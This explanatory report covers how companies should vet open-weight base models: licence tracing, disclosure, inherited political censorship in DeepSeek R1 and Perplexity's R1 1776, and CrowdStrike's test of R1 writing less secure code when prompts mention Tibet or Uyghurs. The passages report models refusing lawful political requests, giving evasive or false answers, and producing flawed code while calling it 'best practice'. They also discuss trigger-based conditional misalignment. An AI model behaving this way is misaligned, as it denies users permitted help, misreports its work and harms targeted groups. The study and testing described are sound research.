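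### Following a licence through copies and descendants

All of this assumes that the company knows which model it has. A model downloaded from a model-sharing site may be a copy, a compressed version or a version that someone else has trained further. The page may not show a licence, and if it does, it gives only a short label, which can be wrong or useless.

SourceForge's *Kimi K2.5*, a mirror of Moonshot's release, lists the licence as "MIT License" and doesn't mention the modification. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts for scanning software, has the full modified text for Kimi K2 but files it under "Permissive", a category that a legal team might approve automatically. The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) labels the licence only as "other", so the reader at least has to open the file to learn the terms.

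A copy of a model can also omit the original name. A Hugging Face user uploaded a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5 as "X-5". Its origin is easy to find because the description still reads *GLM-5* and the page's history records the duplication. If someone instead downloaded the weights and uploaded them again with a new description, the page would have no such history. These individual cases don't show how often labels are wrong, but each could mislead a careful person who checked only the label.

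To trace a licence, a company first records the version of the exact files it plans to use, because a developer can replace a licence file later. It then works back to the parent model. The model's page may name the parent, or the page's history may show that the model was copied from another. If neither helps, the company can check the configuration file, which often gives the model's internal design, and compare the tokenizer with those of known models, as Du did with Composer 2. At each step, the company reads the actual licence file and notes what it requires of derived models. If someone made the model by merging two others, the company needs to trace both.

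Suppose a developer trains Kimi K2.5 on legal documents and labels the result "MIT". Another person compresses that model and keeps the label. A company whose product earns $25 million a month then downloads the compressed version. Despite the MIT labels, the company should display "Kimi K2.5", because Moonshot's condition covers derivative works and neither uploader could remove it. The page the company downloaded from may not mention Kimi K2.5 at all.

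Some licences also put duties on the finished product. One licence in ScanCode LicenseDB requires anyone who offers a product or service that uses the model, "including another AI model", to supply a copy of the agreement with it. A company that never distributes the weights could miss this duty if it reads only the rules on copying them.

This method finds parent models whose weights someone copied. It is much less useful for detecting distillation, because the distilled model can have a different tokenizer and design, and its model page doesn't have to mention the source. For both distillation and rights in the training data, a company has to rely on what the developer is willing to state in writing.

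### What to tell customers

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, withheld the name of the base model behind its Fin Apex. Harvey named Kimi K3 when it announced its legal model, and Thomson Reuters named Qwen as the starting point for its document-review model. Both companies sell to lawyers, who have duties of confidentiality to their own clients and good reason to ask which model processes their documents. Naming the base model lets customers look up what other people have found about it, but doesn't establish that either company tested it for censorship or backdoors.

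A company can have legitimate reasons not to name its base model. Finding a base that suits a task takes time and money, and a rival that learns the answer can skip that work. Sanger said that Cursor had evaluated several bases and found Kimi K2.5 the strongest, a result that is valuable to competitors. An attacker who knows the base can also download the same weights and practise attacks on them, although the company's own training will have changed some of the model's behaviour.

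Cursor's likely reasons are less flattering. VentureBeat points to its valuation of nearly $30 billion, which rested on its being an AI research company, and to the awkwardness of using a Chinese base model during tension between the US and China. The Decoder suspects that Cursor didn't want to concede that it couldn't build a model like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Customers have reason to want to know what is inside a product if knowing would lower their opinion of it.

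Secrecy also does little to stop competitors from identifying the model. Fynn did it with a proxy in a few hours, and Moonshot's staff needed only a tokenizer test. Any serious competitor could have done the same, but a hospital's purchasing department could not, and its contract may forbid it to try. Cursor was unusually careless to leave the name in its traffic, and a product that calls its model only from its own servers gives customers nothing to intercept. Even so, secrecy mainly keeps customers from knowing which model they are using, because competitors can often find out anyway.

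Customers have practical reasons to know which base model a product uses. A public body or a bank may have rules about suppliers from certain countries. A security team that reads about a new fault in Kimi K2.5 needs to know whether any of its organisation's software uses that model. Someone who uses an assistant to summarise the news may want to know whose limits on political speech it may have inherited. Telling these customers only that the model is proprietary doesn't give them the information they need, even when it is technically true of the final weights.

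As a compromise for business customers, the application company can name the base model, its version and its host under a confidentiality agreement, and promise notice before changing any of them. The customer's lawyers and security staff can then review the model, while most rivals don't learn which one it is. Individual users don't negotiate contracts, so a consumer product should name its base model publicly. Where a licence requires the product to display the model's name, as Kimi's does for large products, the company can't keep it secret unless a private agreement waives the requirement.

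Cursor now does more or less this. Cursor's *Composer*, the current product page, states that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 release as Composer 2. The page also quotes praise from engineers at Coinbase and Ramp. Cursor chose those quotations, so some customers may still have left, but naming a Chinese base evidently hasn't made the product unsellable. The company, since renamed Grok Build, is training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceXAI. When it moves customers to that model, what it told them in 2026 about the base model will be out of date, and anyone who approved Composer because of what they knew about Kimi will have to review it again.

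## Perplexity's R1 1776: finding and removing inherited censorship

Customers can't tell how a product will answer a question about Taiwan just from knowing that it is built on Kimi or DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On many political questions, it skipped those steps and either refused or gave the Chinese government's position. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had trained to answer such questions. Some outside researchers who have since tested R1 1776 found censorship that Perplexity's own tests had missed.

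### How censorship gets into the weights

A developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. If state media supply much of the text on a subject, the model learns their claims along with their wording. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment from a study in *Nature*. Researchers took Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

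Developers can deliberately add censorship during post-training. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). By November 2025, 611 services had completed the registration required before public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

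A model can learn to censor a topic from very little training. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its maths and science scores were about the same as without the 30 answers, so a company that compared only benchmark scores would have missed the censorship.

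The service that runs a model can also add a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors and put them to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 when they ran the weights themselves, but the same model was much stricter on the official chat website.

A company that runs the weights elsewhere avoids these filters. That solves most of the problem for a model like QwQ-32B, but R1 still censored its answers when the researchers ran it this way, because DeepSeek had trained the behaviour into the weights.

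Starting from an earlier version of the model may not help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek checkpoints from before the models were trained to follow instructions. In both, political topics sensitive in China stood out from other topics, while in a Llama 2 control they did not. This suggests that the models handle these topics differently internally, though it doesn't establish that anyone intended it.

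### Why counting refusals isn't enough

The easiest test is to ask a few hundred political questions and search the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer". This finds refusals but misses *evasion*, where the model responds without answering the question or refers the user to an official source, and *omission*, where it answers but leaves out important facts. It also misses the *official line*, a fluent and confident answer that presents a government's position as fact.

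Of the 10,030 censored R1 answers that Naseh and colleagues collected, 97.3% gave the official line and only 2.7% were refusals, so a test that counts only refusals would have caught about 270 of them. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 gave an answer that included the claim that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and a hopeful statement about reunification. Someone who knew little about Taiwan might take that for an ordinary answer.

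Evasion depends heavily on the language of the request. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested four Chinese models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) and found that deflections and heavily qualified half-answers made up 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. A company that tested only in English, or counted only refusals, would underestimate the censorship.

Omission is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts belong in the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 often-censored topics. In nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words related to the question than the answer did. I think this is fairly weak evidence on its own, since reasoning tends to be longer and to repeat the question.

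Some answers are false, and a test that only counts refusals would score them as successes. One Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 topics that R1 censored. It then built a multilingual classifier to recognise questions on those topics and used it to gather 40,000 user prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Using prompts from users was sensible because experts tend to phrase invented questions more neatly than the public phrases real ones. Perplexity trained R1 on the prompts paired with factual answers, but did not disclose where the answers came from.

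eWeek describes one example of the difference, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation against American companies.

Perplexity put together more than 1,000 examples in several languages to test for censorship. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also ran standard benchmarks to see whether the retraining had damaged anything else. Its model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the retrained model performed on par with the original in maths and reasoning.

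The test was good in that it checked for evasion as well as refusal. But Perplexity wrote the test after also choosing the topics and building the training data, so a topic its experts overlooked could have been missing from both the training data and the test.

### Where the censorship came back

In the largest outside test of R1 1776, Naseh and colleagues sent it all 10,030 questions that R1 censors, in English, and found no censored answers. For 600 of the questions, they also got the original R1 to reason about the subject, then compared its answers with R1 1776's. One OpenAI model judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%.

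Those percentages don't measure how many errors R1 1776 made, because the judges had to pick a winner even when both answers were good. But training a model to answer every question can teach it to answer when it doesn't know, and some of R1 1776's errors were serious. It described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false.

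Tests of R1 1776 in Chinese produced conflicting results. BusinessGhana's *AI’s answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that the model refused many requests phrased in Chinese. In a test covering 11 languages, Microsoft found that the model answered about 99% of questions on subjects that R1 had blocked. The two tests used different prompts, and nobody had verified the translations in the test BusinessGhana reports, so both results could be correct.

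Quantizing, the compression that hosts often use to save money, can make R1 1776 refuse topics it would otherwise answer. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gets a model to list subjects it avoids, then checks each one with six separate requests. When the researchers ran it on a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, the 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen, that the full-precision version answered.

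A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's paid service had been running a compressed version of the model, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025, but for several weeks some paying customers may have received a more censored model than the one it had tested.

A discussion post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers a plausible explanation. Suppose a host rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01. If retraining moved a weight from 0.412 in R1 to 0.414, both values round to 0.41 and the change is lost. If retraining made many changes this small, rounding could erase most of its effect while the original censorship, learned over much more training, survives. Nobody in the discussion had measured the changes, so this remains a guess.

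The system prompt and reasoning setting can also affect whether a model complies with a request. SpeechMap, a public project that tests whether models will write contentious political speech, reports that Grok 4 Fast's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% after xAI rewrote its system prompt. A higher score means the model complied with more requests. A later Grok model scored 98.2% with reasoning on and 62.6% with it off. Verint, the call-centre software company, runs its Qwen model with reasoning off, so published results for a model with reasoning on might not apply to its product.

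### Microsoft's version, and American politics

Microsoft also retrained R1 to make MAI-DS-R1, using about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics with reported biases and another 110,000 on safety. Microsoft used R1 itself to write the reasoning and answers for this training, which suggests that R1 already contained much of the information missing from its answers.

Microsoft compared R1 1776 with its own retrained model, MAI-DS-R1, on 3,300 questions that R1 had blocked. The two answered the same share, but MAI-DS-R1's answers scored higher for relevance. According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, the comparison also showed that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at maths problems in Chinese, which Perplexity hadn't mentioned. Perplexity's claim that maths was unaffected may still hold for the benchmarks it ran, but a company with Chinese-speaking customers would have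 needed one that tested maths in Chinese.

Neither model became much more open on other subjects. Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* describes a SpeechMap comparison in which both models' willingness to write American political speech changed only slightly. MAI-DS-R1 refused more often than any other model based on DeepSeek V3, probably because of its extra safety training. A company that picks a model because its developer calls it "uncensored" should ask which subjects the developer retrained it on.

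Retrained versions also go out of date, and hosts can stop offering them. No provider on the marketplace OpenRouter has served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025. A company that wants DeepSeek V4 can't add Perplexity's 2025 work to it, because that retraining changed R1's weights. Someone would have to retrain V4 and repeat the testing.

### The same questions put to different models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain the gap on the political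 ones. However, most of these models date from 2023, and the study can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English requests when the cities were Chinese, 24.0% when they were in a foreign democracy, and 28.5% when the place was fictional. Since the task stayed the same, general caution can't explain the higher refusal rate for Chinese cities.

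The models also refused more often when a request involved organising people than when it only expressed an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%), even when the activity supported the government. A product that helps people plan events or campaigns is therefore more likely to meet refusals than one that answers history questions. But Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the developer's own service as refusals, and their experiment can't show whether a refusal came from a filter or from the weights. A company that runs the weights on another host might see fewer refusals.

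The user's language can matter as much as the subject. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have made Kimi look nearly uncensored. (CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models earlier, but on fewer questions, so the scores in its two reports aren't comparable.)

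American models aren't neutral either. In Liu and colagues' experiment, four of them refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, tested ten models, most of them American, on requests for political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that, on average, they refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump and refused all five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

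The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that a model's refusals may carry over to every product that uses it, and this applies to American models as much as Chinese ones. Political leanings can also affect the answers a model does give. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. How favourable the descriptions were varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question, and American models differed from one another on progressive values.

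A company that switches from Claude to DeepSeek replaces one model's political tendencies with another's. It should ask both models the same political questions, because its customers will notice the difference.

### A matched test, worked through

Suppose a company that sells a news assistant to readers of English and Chinese wants to know whether a new model treats Chinese politics differently from similar subjects elsewhere. It asks the model, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and, for comparison, "What happened in Gwangju in 1980?" In Gwangju, South Korean soldiers also crushed a pro-democracy protest.

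Before looking at any answers, an editor lists five facts that a good answer to either question should contain. People protested for democracy, the government imposed martial law, soldiers killed civilians, the death toll is disputed, and the authorities suppressed discussion afterwards. The company asks each question ten times in each language, through the finished product. A reader then counts the refusals. In the remaining answers, the reader counts how many of the five facts are missing and how many claims are false. The results might look like this (I made up the numbers to show the method):

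| Question | Refusals out of 10 | Facts missing out of 5, average | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwangju, in English | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tiananmen, in English | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Gwangju, in Chinese | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tiananmen, in Chinese | 2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The model answers the Tiananmen question in Chinese 80% of the time, but those answers omit an average of 3.8 of the five facts, which a count of refusals would miss. Weaker writing in Chinese doesn't fully explain this, because the Chinese answers in the Gwangju row omit only 0.8. The subject accounts for the other 3.0, compared with 1.0 in English. If the old model's gap between the two subjects in English was also about 1.0, the switch has changed little for English readers but a lot for Chinese readers.

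One pair proves very little, because the model may know more about one event than the other, so a test needs dozens of pairs. If the product carries out tasks, the company can change only the place names, as Liu and colleagues did, which avoids having to find two equally famous events. Adding a fictional place shows whether the model reacts to China in particular or to any named location.

The company can take some of its questions from published sets. Pan and Xu have published their 145 prompts, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes samples from a set of 30 neutrally worded questions, such as one on media freedom in China. Not every published set is suitable, though. Naseh and colleagues checked a public set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political topics and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, mostly because the requests were harmful.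 Refusing harmful requests isn't censorship, so the company should drop any prompt that several unrelated models also refuse.

A company with hundreds of answers to score can have another language model do most of the work. Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers, whose verdicts closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 answers. But the reviewing model may itself be politically biased. Having it check answers against a written list of facts leaves less room for that bias than asking "Is this answer biased?", though someone who reads Chinese should still check a sample.

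### Does an invoicing product need this?

Customers of many products, such as coding or invoicing software, almost never ask about Tiananmen. Interconnects doubts that many companies adopting Chinese models will care how the models handle questions about China, and points out that on other subjects these models are often more permissive than American ones.

Some evidence supports this view even for products that handle political text. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship. R1 seems to have reacted to direct questions rather than to sensitive material, which is good news for translation services and for email assistants like Lindy's. But this was one model from early 2025, and the paper doesn't describe checking the outputs fact by fact against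 the originals. A translation company could do this cheaply, since the source text already contains the facts to check.

Censorship matters more in news and education products, because their users ask direct questions about history and politics. A pupil who gets a fluent answer that repeats the Chinese government's position may not realize that anything is missing. Censorship can also affect financial products, as the question about Nvidia's share price shows. Even in coding, CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive words in a prompt could make R1's code less secure.

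No published study seems to have tested whether a company's own training for an unrelated task, such as invoicing, would remove a model's political censorship.

The closest evidence comes from distillation. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that it had made with R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter model with questions that started from its own list of avoided subjects, and found that it refused across a wide range of Chinese political topics. The two teams phrased their questions and defined censorship differently, so a clean result on one set of questions isn't enough to rule out censorship. In both cases, any censorship had to pass from R1 into another model, whereas a company that fine-tunes R1 directly starts with all of it.

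Perplexity trained R1 1776 on 40,000 prompts about the censored topics, and compressing the model still brought back some of the censorship. Training on invoices, which never mention those topics, is unlikely to work better. It might weaken the censorship by accident, but a company can only find out by asking the model about those topics again after training.

For an invoicing product, 20 matched pairs and a few documents with Taiwanese addresses would probably be enough. The company can also tell the assistant to decline anything that isn't about invoices, in which case it will refuse to discuss both Tiananmen and Gwangju.

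## CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1: less secure code after politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published in November 2025 by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike reported that such details could affect work that has nothing to do with politics. For example, an invoicing product whose users never ask about Tibet may still have a customer there, and that customer's address can end up in a prompt. The study's best-known number is weak evidence, and nobody has clearly reproduced it, but the test is well designed and an application company can copy it cheaply.

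### 30,250 requests for code

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and paired each task with 121 versions of a system prompt. Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Most then added a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, for 30,250 runs per model. It used the full R1 weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the answers.

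Another language model acted as judge, scoring the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 of the answers by hand, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If the judge made mistakes equally often with and without the political words, those mistakes would make a real difference in security look smaller. The mistakes would be a bigger problem if the word "Tibet" in a code comment influenced the judge too, and CrowdStrike doesn't report removing such words before scoring.

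R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added context. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* reports rates of 16% for a Western reasoning model with 120 billion parameters, 43% for a smaller model distilled from R1, and 51% for a Western 70-billion-parameter model without reasoning. CrowdStrike did not name the two Western models. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is still about half the rate of the Western 70-billion-parameter model with no political words in the prompt, so a company that switched from R1 to that model because of this study would probably have ended up with less secure code.

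### Insecure payment code, and refusals after a finished plan

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for PHP code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when the prompt gave no context. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, read users' data in an insecure way and produced invalid PHP. It also told the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

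In a second example, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, using a longer prompt with several political references. R1 built a working site with a signup form and an admin panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, R1 stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws. VentureBeat reported that the flaws disappeared in the fan club version, but CrowdStrike said only that they were less severe.

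R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. When it refused, it often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then answered only that it couldn't assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the test shows only that the refusal came from the weights, not that a separate mechanism caused it.

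The difference between 45% and almost zero is far too large to be chance. Refusals are also easier for a company to handle than bad code, because the customer can see them. A customer who receives a working website with an open admin panel may not notice the problem until an attacker exploits it.

### How strong is the 27.2% figure?

CrowdStrike describes the rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%. This is a relative increase, and it works out to 43% (8.2 divided by 19). The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable pieces of code in every 100.

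Each version of the prompt had 250 runs (50 tasks, five times each), and 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. A model's answers vary, so another 250 runs would give a slightly different rate. The *standard error* estimates how much a result typically varies by chance. Assuming that the baseline also comes from 250 runs, and treating every run as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points.

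The difference is about 2.2 standard errors (8.2 / 3.75). If the added words had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. That would be moderately good evidence for a single comparison planned in advance.

But CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline. Even if none of the added words had any effect, about three or four of the 120 would differ from it by this much, and roughly half of those would look worse. This is the *multiple comparisons* problem. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A single version would then need a rate of about 33%, 14 points above the baseline, to be statistically significant.

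Running each task five times per prompt also makes the uncertainty harder to estimate. If R1 always gets one task wrong, with or without Tibet in the prompt, we can't learn anything about the word's effect from that task's ten runs. If the word matters for only a few kinds of task, the result depends heavily on which 50 tasks CrowdStrike chose. The simple formula can overstate or understate the uncertainty. It would be better to calculate the difference for each task and see how much the 50 differences vary.

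CrowdStrike published the list of added phrases but no table of results for them, so outsiders can't compare the results phrase by phrase. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2025) complains that CrowdStrike may have picked out particularly bad results. He notes that it gave a rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet.

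The *Washington Post* had reported more figures from CrowdStrike's experiment in September, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces part of that report. Requests involving industrial control systems were the riskiest type, with flaws in 22.8% of answers when no place or group was mentioned. That is a fairer baseline for the Tibet figure, since only the place changes.

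| Comparison | Flaw rates | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against no context | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Control system in Tibet, against control system alone | 27.2% and 22.8% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Control system run by Islamic State, against control system alone | 42.1% and 22.8% | 19.3 | About 3.4 |

Almost half of the 8.2 points therefore seems to come from the words "industrial control system". The remaining difference for Tibet could easily be due to chance. The Islamic State result is much harder to explain by chance, even though R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, leaving about 100 answers to score (an assumption used in the table). But Western models also refuse to help Islamic State, so this result is weak evidence about Chinese political censorship.

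CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle the question. Its list contains 13 particular organisations, 12 general settings and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in the last two. Combining every setting with every place or group gives 108 versions, and adding the 13 organisations on their own gives exactly 121. If that was the design, Tibet appeared in 12 versions, or 3,000 runs, and CrowdStrike could compare these with 3,000 runs that named no place. The standard error would be about one point, so an increase of three or four points would be convincing.

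CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, and it may have used these larger groups to reach that conclusion. It doesn't name the statistical test or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. The claim is plausible, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish it.

CrowdStrike also sells security software, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code, and its article ends with an offer of a free trial. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the study, but it is a good reason to ask for the full table, which CrowdStrike could easily publish.

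### Why would Tibet affect a payment form?

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Some coverage was less careful. VentureBeat, for example, wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" China's rules and that it "knew".

Instead, CrowdStrike suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. In the original experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, and it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. CrowdStrike proposes roughly the reverse, that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which made its code worse.

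A later experiment makes this kind of accidental trigger more believable. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The training included no instruction to treat questions about the sea differently. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were harmful when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

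The same team trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models then passed standard tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training. An application company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data shouldn't assume this removes such triggers.

However, Dubiński and colleagues deliberately put harmful examples into the training data, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek's data contained anything similar. CrowdStrike did not run a direct test, which would train a model only to avoid political subjects and then check whether its code gets worse when a prompt mentions them.

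The *Washington Post* report raises the possibility of deliberate sabotage, but it also suggests a simpler explanation, that code from regions such as Tibet may be of lower quality in the training data. The extra words may also just distract the model. Comparing prompts that mention Tibet with prompts that mention a similar place that isn't politically sensitive in China would help to show whether the effect comes from distraction or politics. For a company deciding whether to use the model, the cause matters less than whether the effect is real, since insecure code is equally dangerous either way.

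### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers in an AI safety training programme tried to reproduce the finding on R1 and couldn't. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes testing two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. The team also tried simpler yes-or-no scoring, ordinary programming problems, and 282 samples from a public security test that doesn't use a language model as judge. They saw no noticeable difference in any of them.

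This is evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. With 100 runs per version, an increase from 19% to 27.2% would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so a test of that size would usually miss it. The team's scoring also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. The 282-sample test had a better chance of finding the effect. The team lacked a security background and had to guess details that CrowdStrike left out.

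In the same attempt, R1 solved programming problems normally for a company described as promoting Falun Gong, and started refusing only when the prompt called the group terrorist. The 45% refusal rate may therefore depend on the task or the wording.

*What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen, is the closest follow-up on newer models. It compared code written for a neutral user with code written for a supposed US government agency. With the agency as the user, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor's Composer 2 is built on. The score for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%, meaning its code was more secure for the agency.

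The Qwen result is large enough that a company using Qwen3-Coder for government work should run its own test. But Booz Allen gives no margins of error, and it scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. That averages fewer than eight scored answers for each combination of the five models and 27 prompt versions. Booz Allen also reports that the Chinese models refused every China-related request in one set, but its chart shows average refusal rates no higher than 80%.

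Booz Allen's prompts used CrowdStrike's wording and included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, as well as harmless controls such as a local restaurant. Its report gives no vulnerability rates for any of these, so it doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's main claim holds for newer models. It does show V4-Pro refusing to write a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, with reasoning that mentions China's ban on the group.

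Outside experts disagreed about Booz Allen's report. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the company had not published enough evidence to support its causal claims. The independent researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible, but thought the difference was probably small in practice and that Chinese developers were unlikely to have planted these triggers. Booz Allen used the models online, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the service running them. It also sells AI testing and recommends banning Chinese models from US government work, so it has a commercial interest much like CrowdStrike's.

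### Testing irrelevant context in a company's own product

A company can run the same kind of test on any product by keeping the task fixed, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, and comparing the error rates. Unlike asking the model political questions, this test uses tasks that have nothing to do with politics.

The details should be ones that the product puts in its prompts, such as customers' names, addresses and industries. These can end up in a prompt without the user typing them. Heim pointed out that a coding assistant may read a file whose licence notice names the company or agency that owns it. An email assistant's input includes signatures and postal addresses.

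As with the political questions, each sensitive detail needs a less sensitive match, such as a bank in Kathmandu for a bank in Lhasa. Comparing the Lhasa bank with a blank prompt would not separate the effect of mentioning Tibet from the effect of adding any context, which can also change the results. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 18 descriptions of the programmer they were helping. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness was an average of 1.54 points lower than with a neutral prompt, while the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did better with every description. The descriptions had no systematic effect on security flaws.

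Context can also impair coding in models with no connection to Chinese politics. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 12 coding tasks under four system prompts, running each combination five times. When the prompt described Claude Opus as a research librarian, the model wrote no code in 12 of 60 answers, and its average correctness score fell from 0.92 to 0.67. The experiment took 480 answers, which a small company could easily afford to generate.

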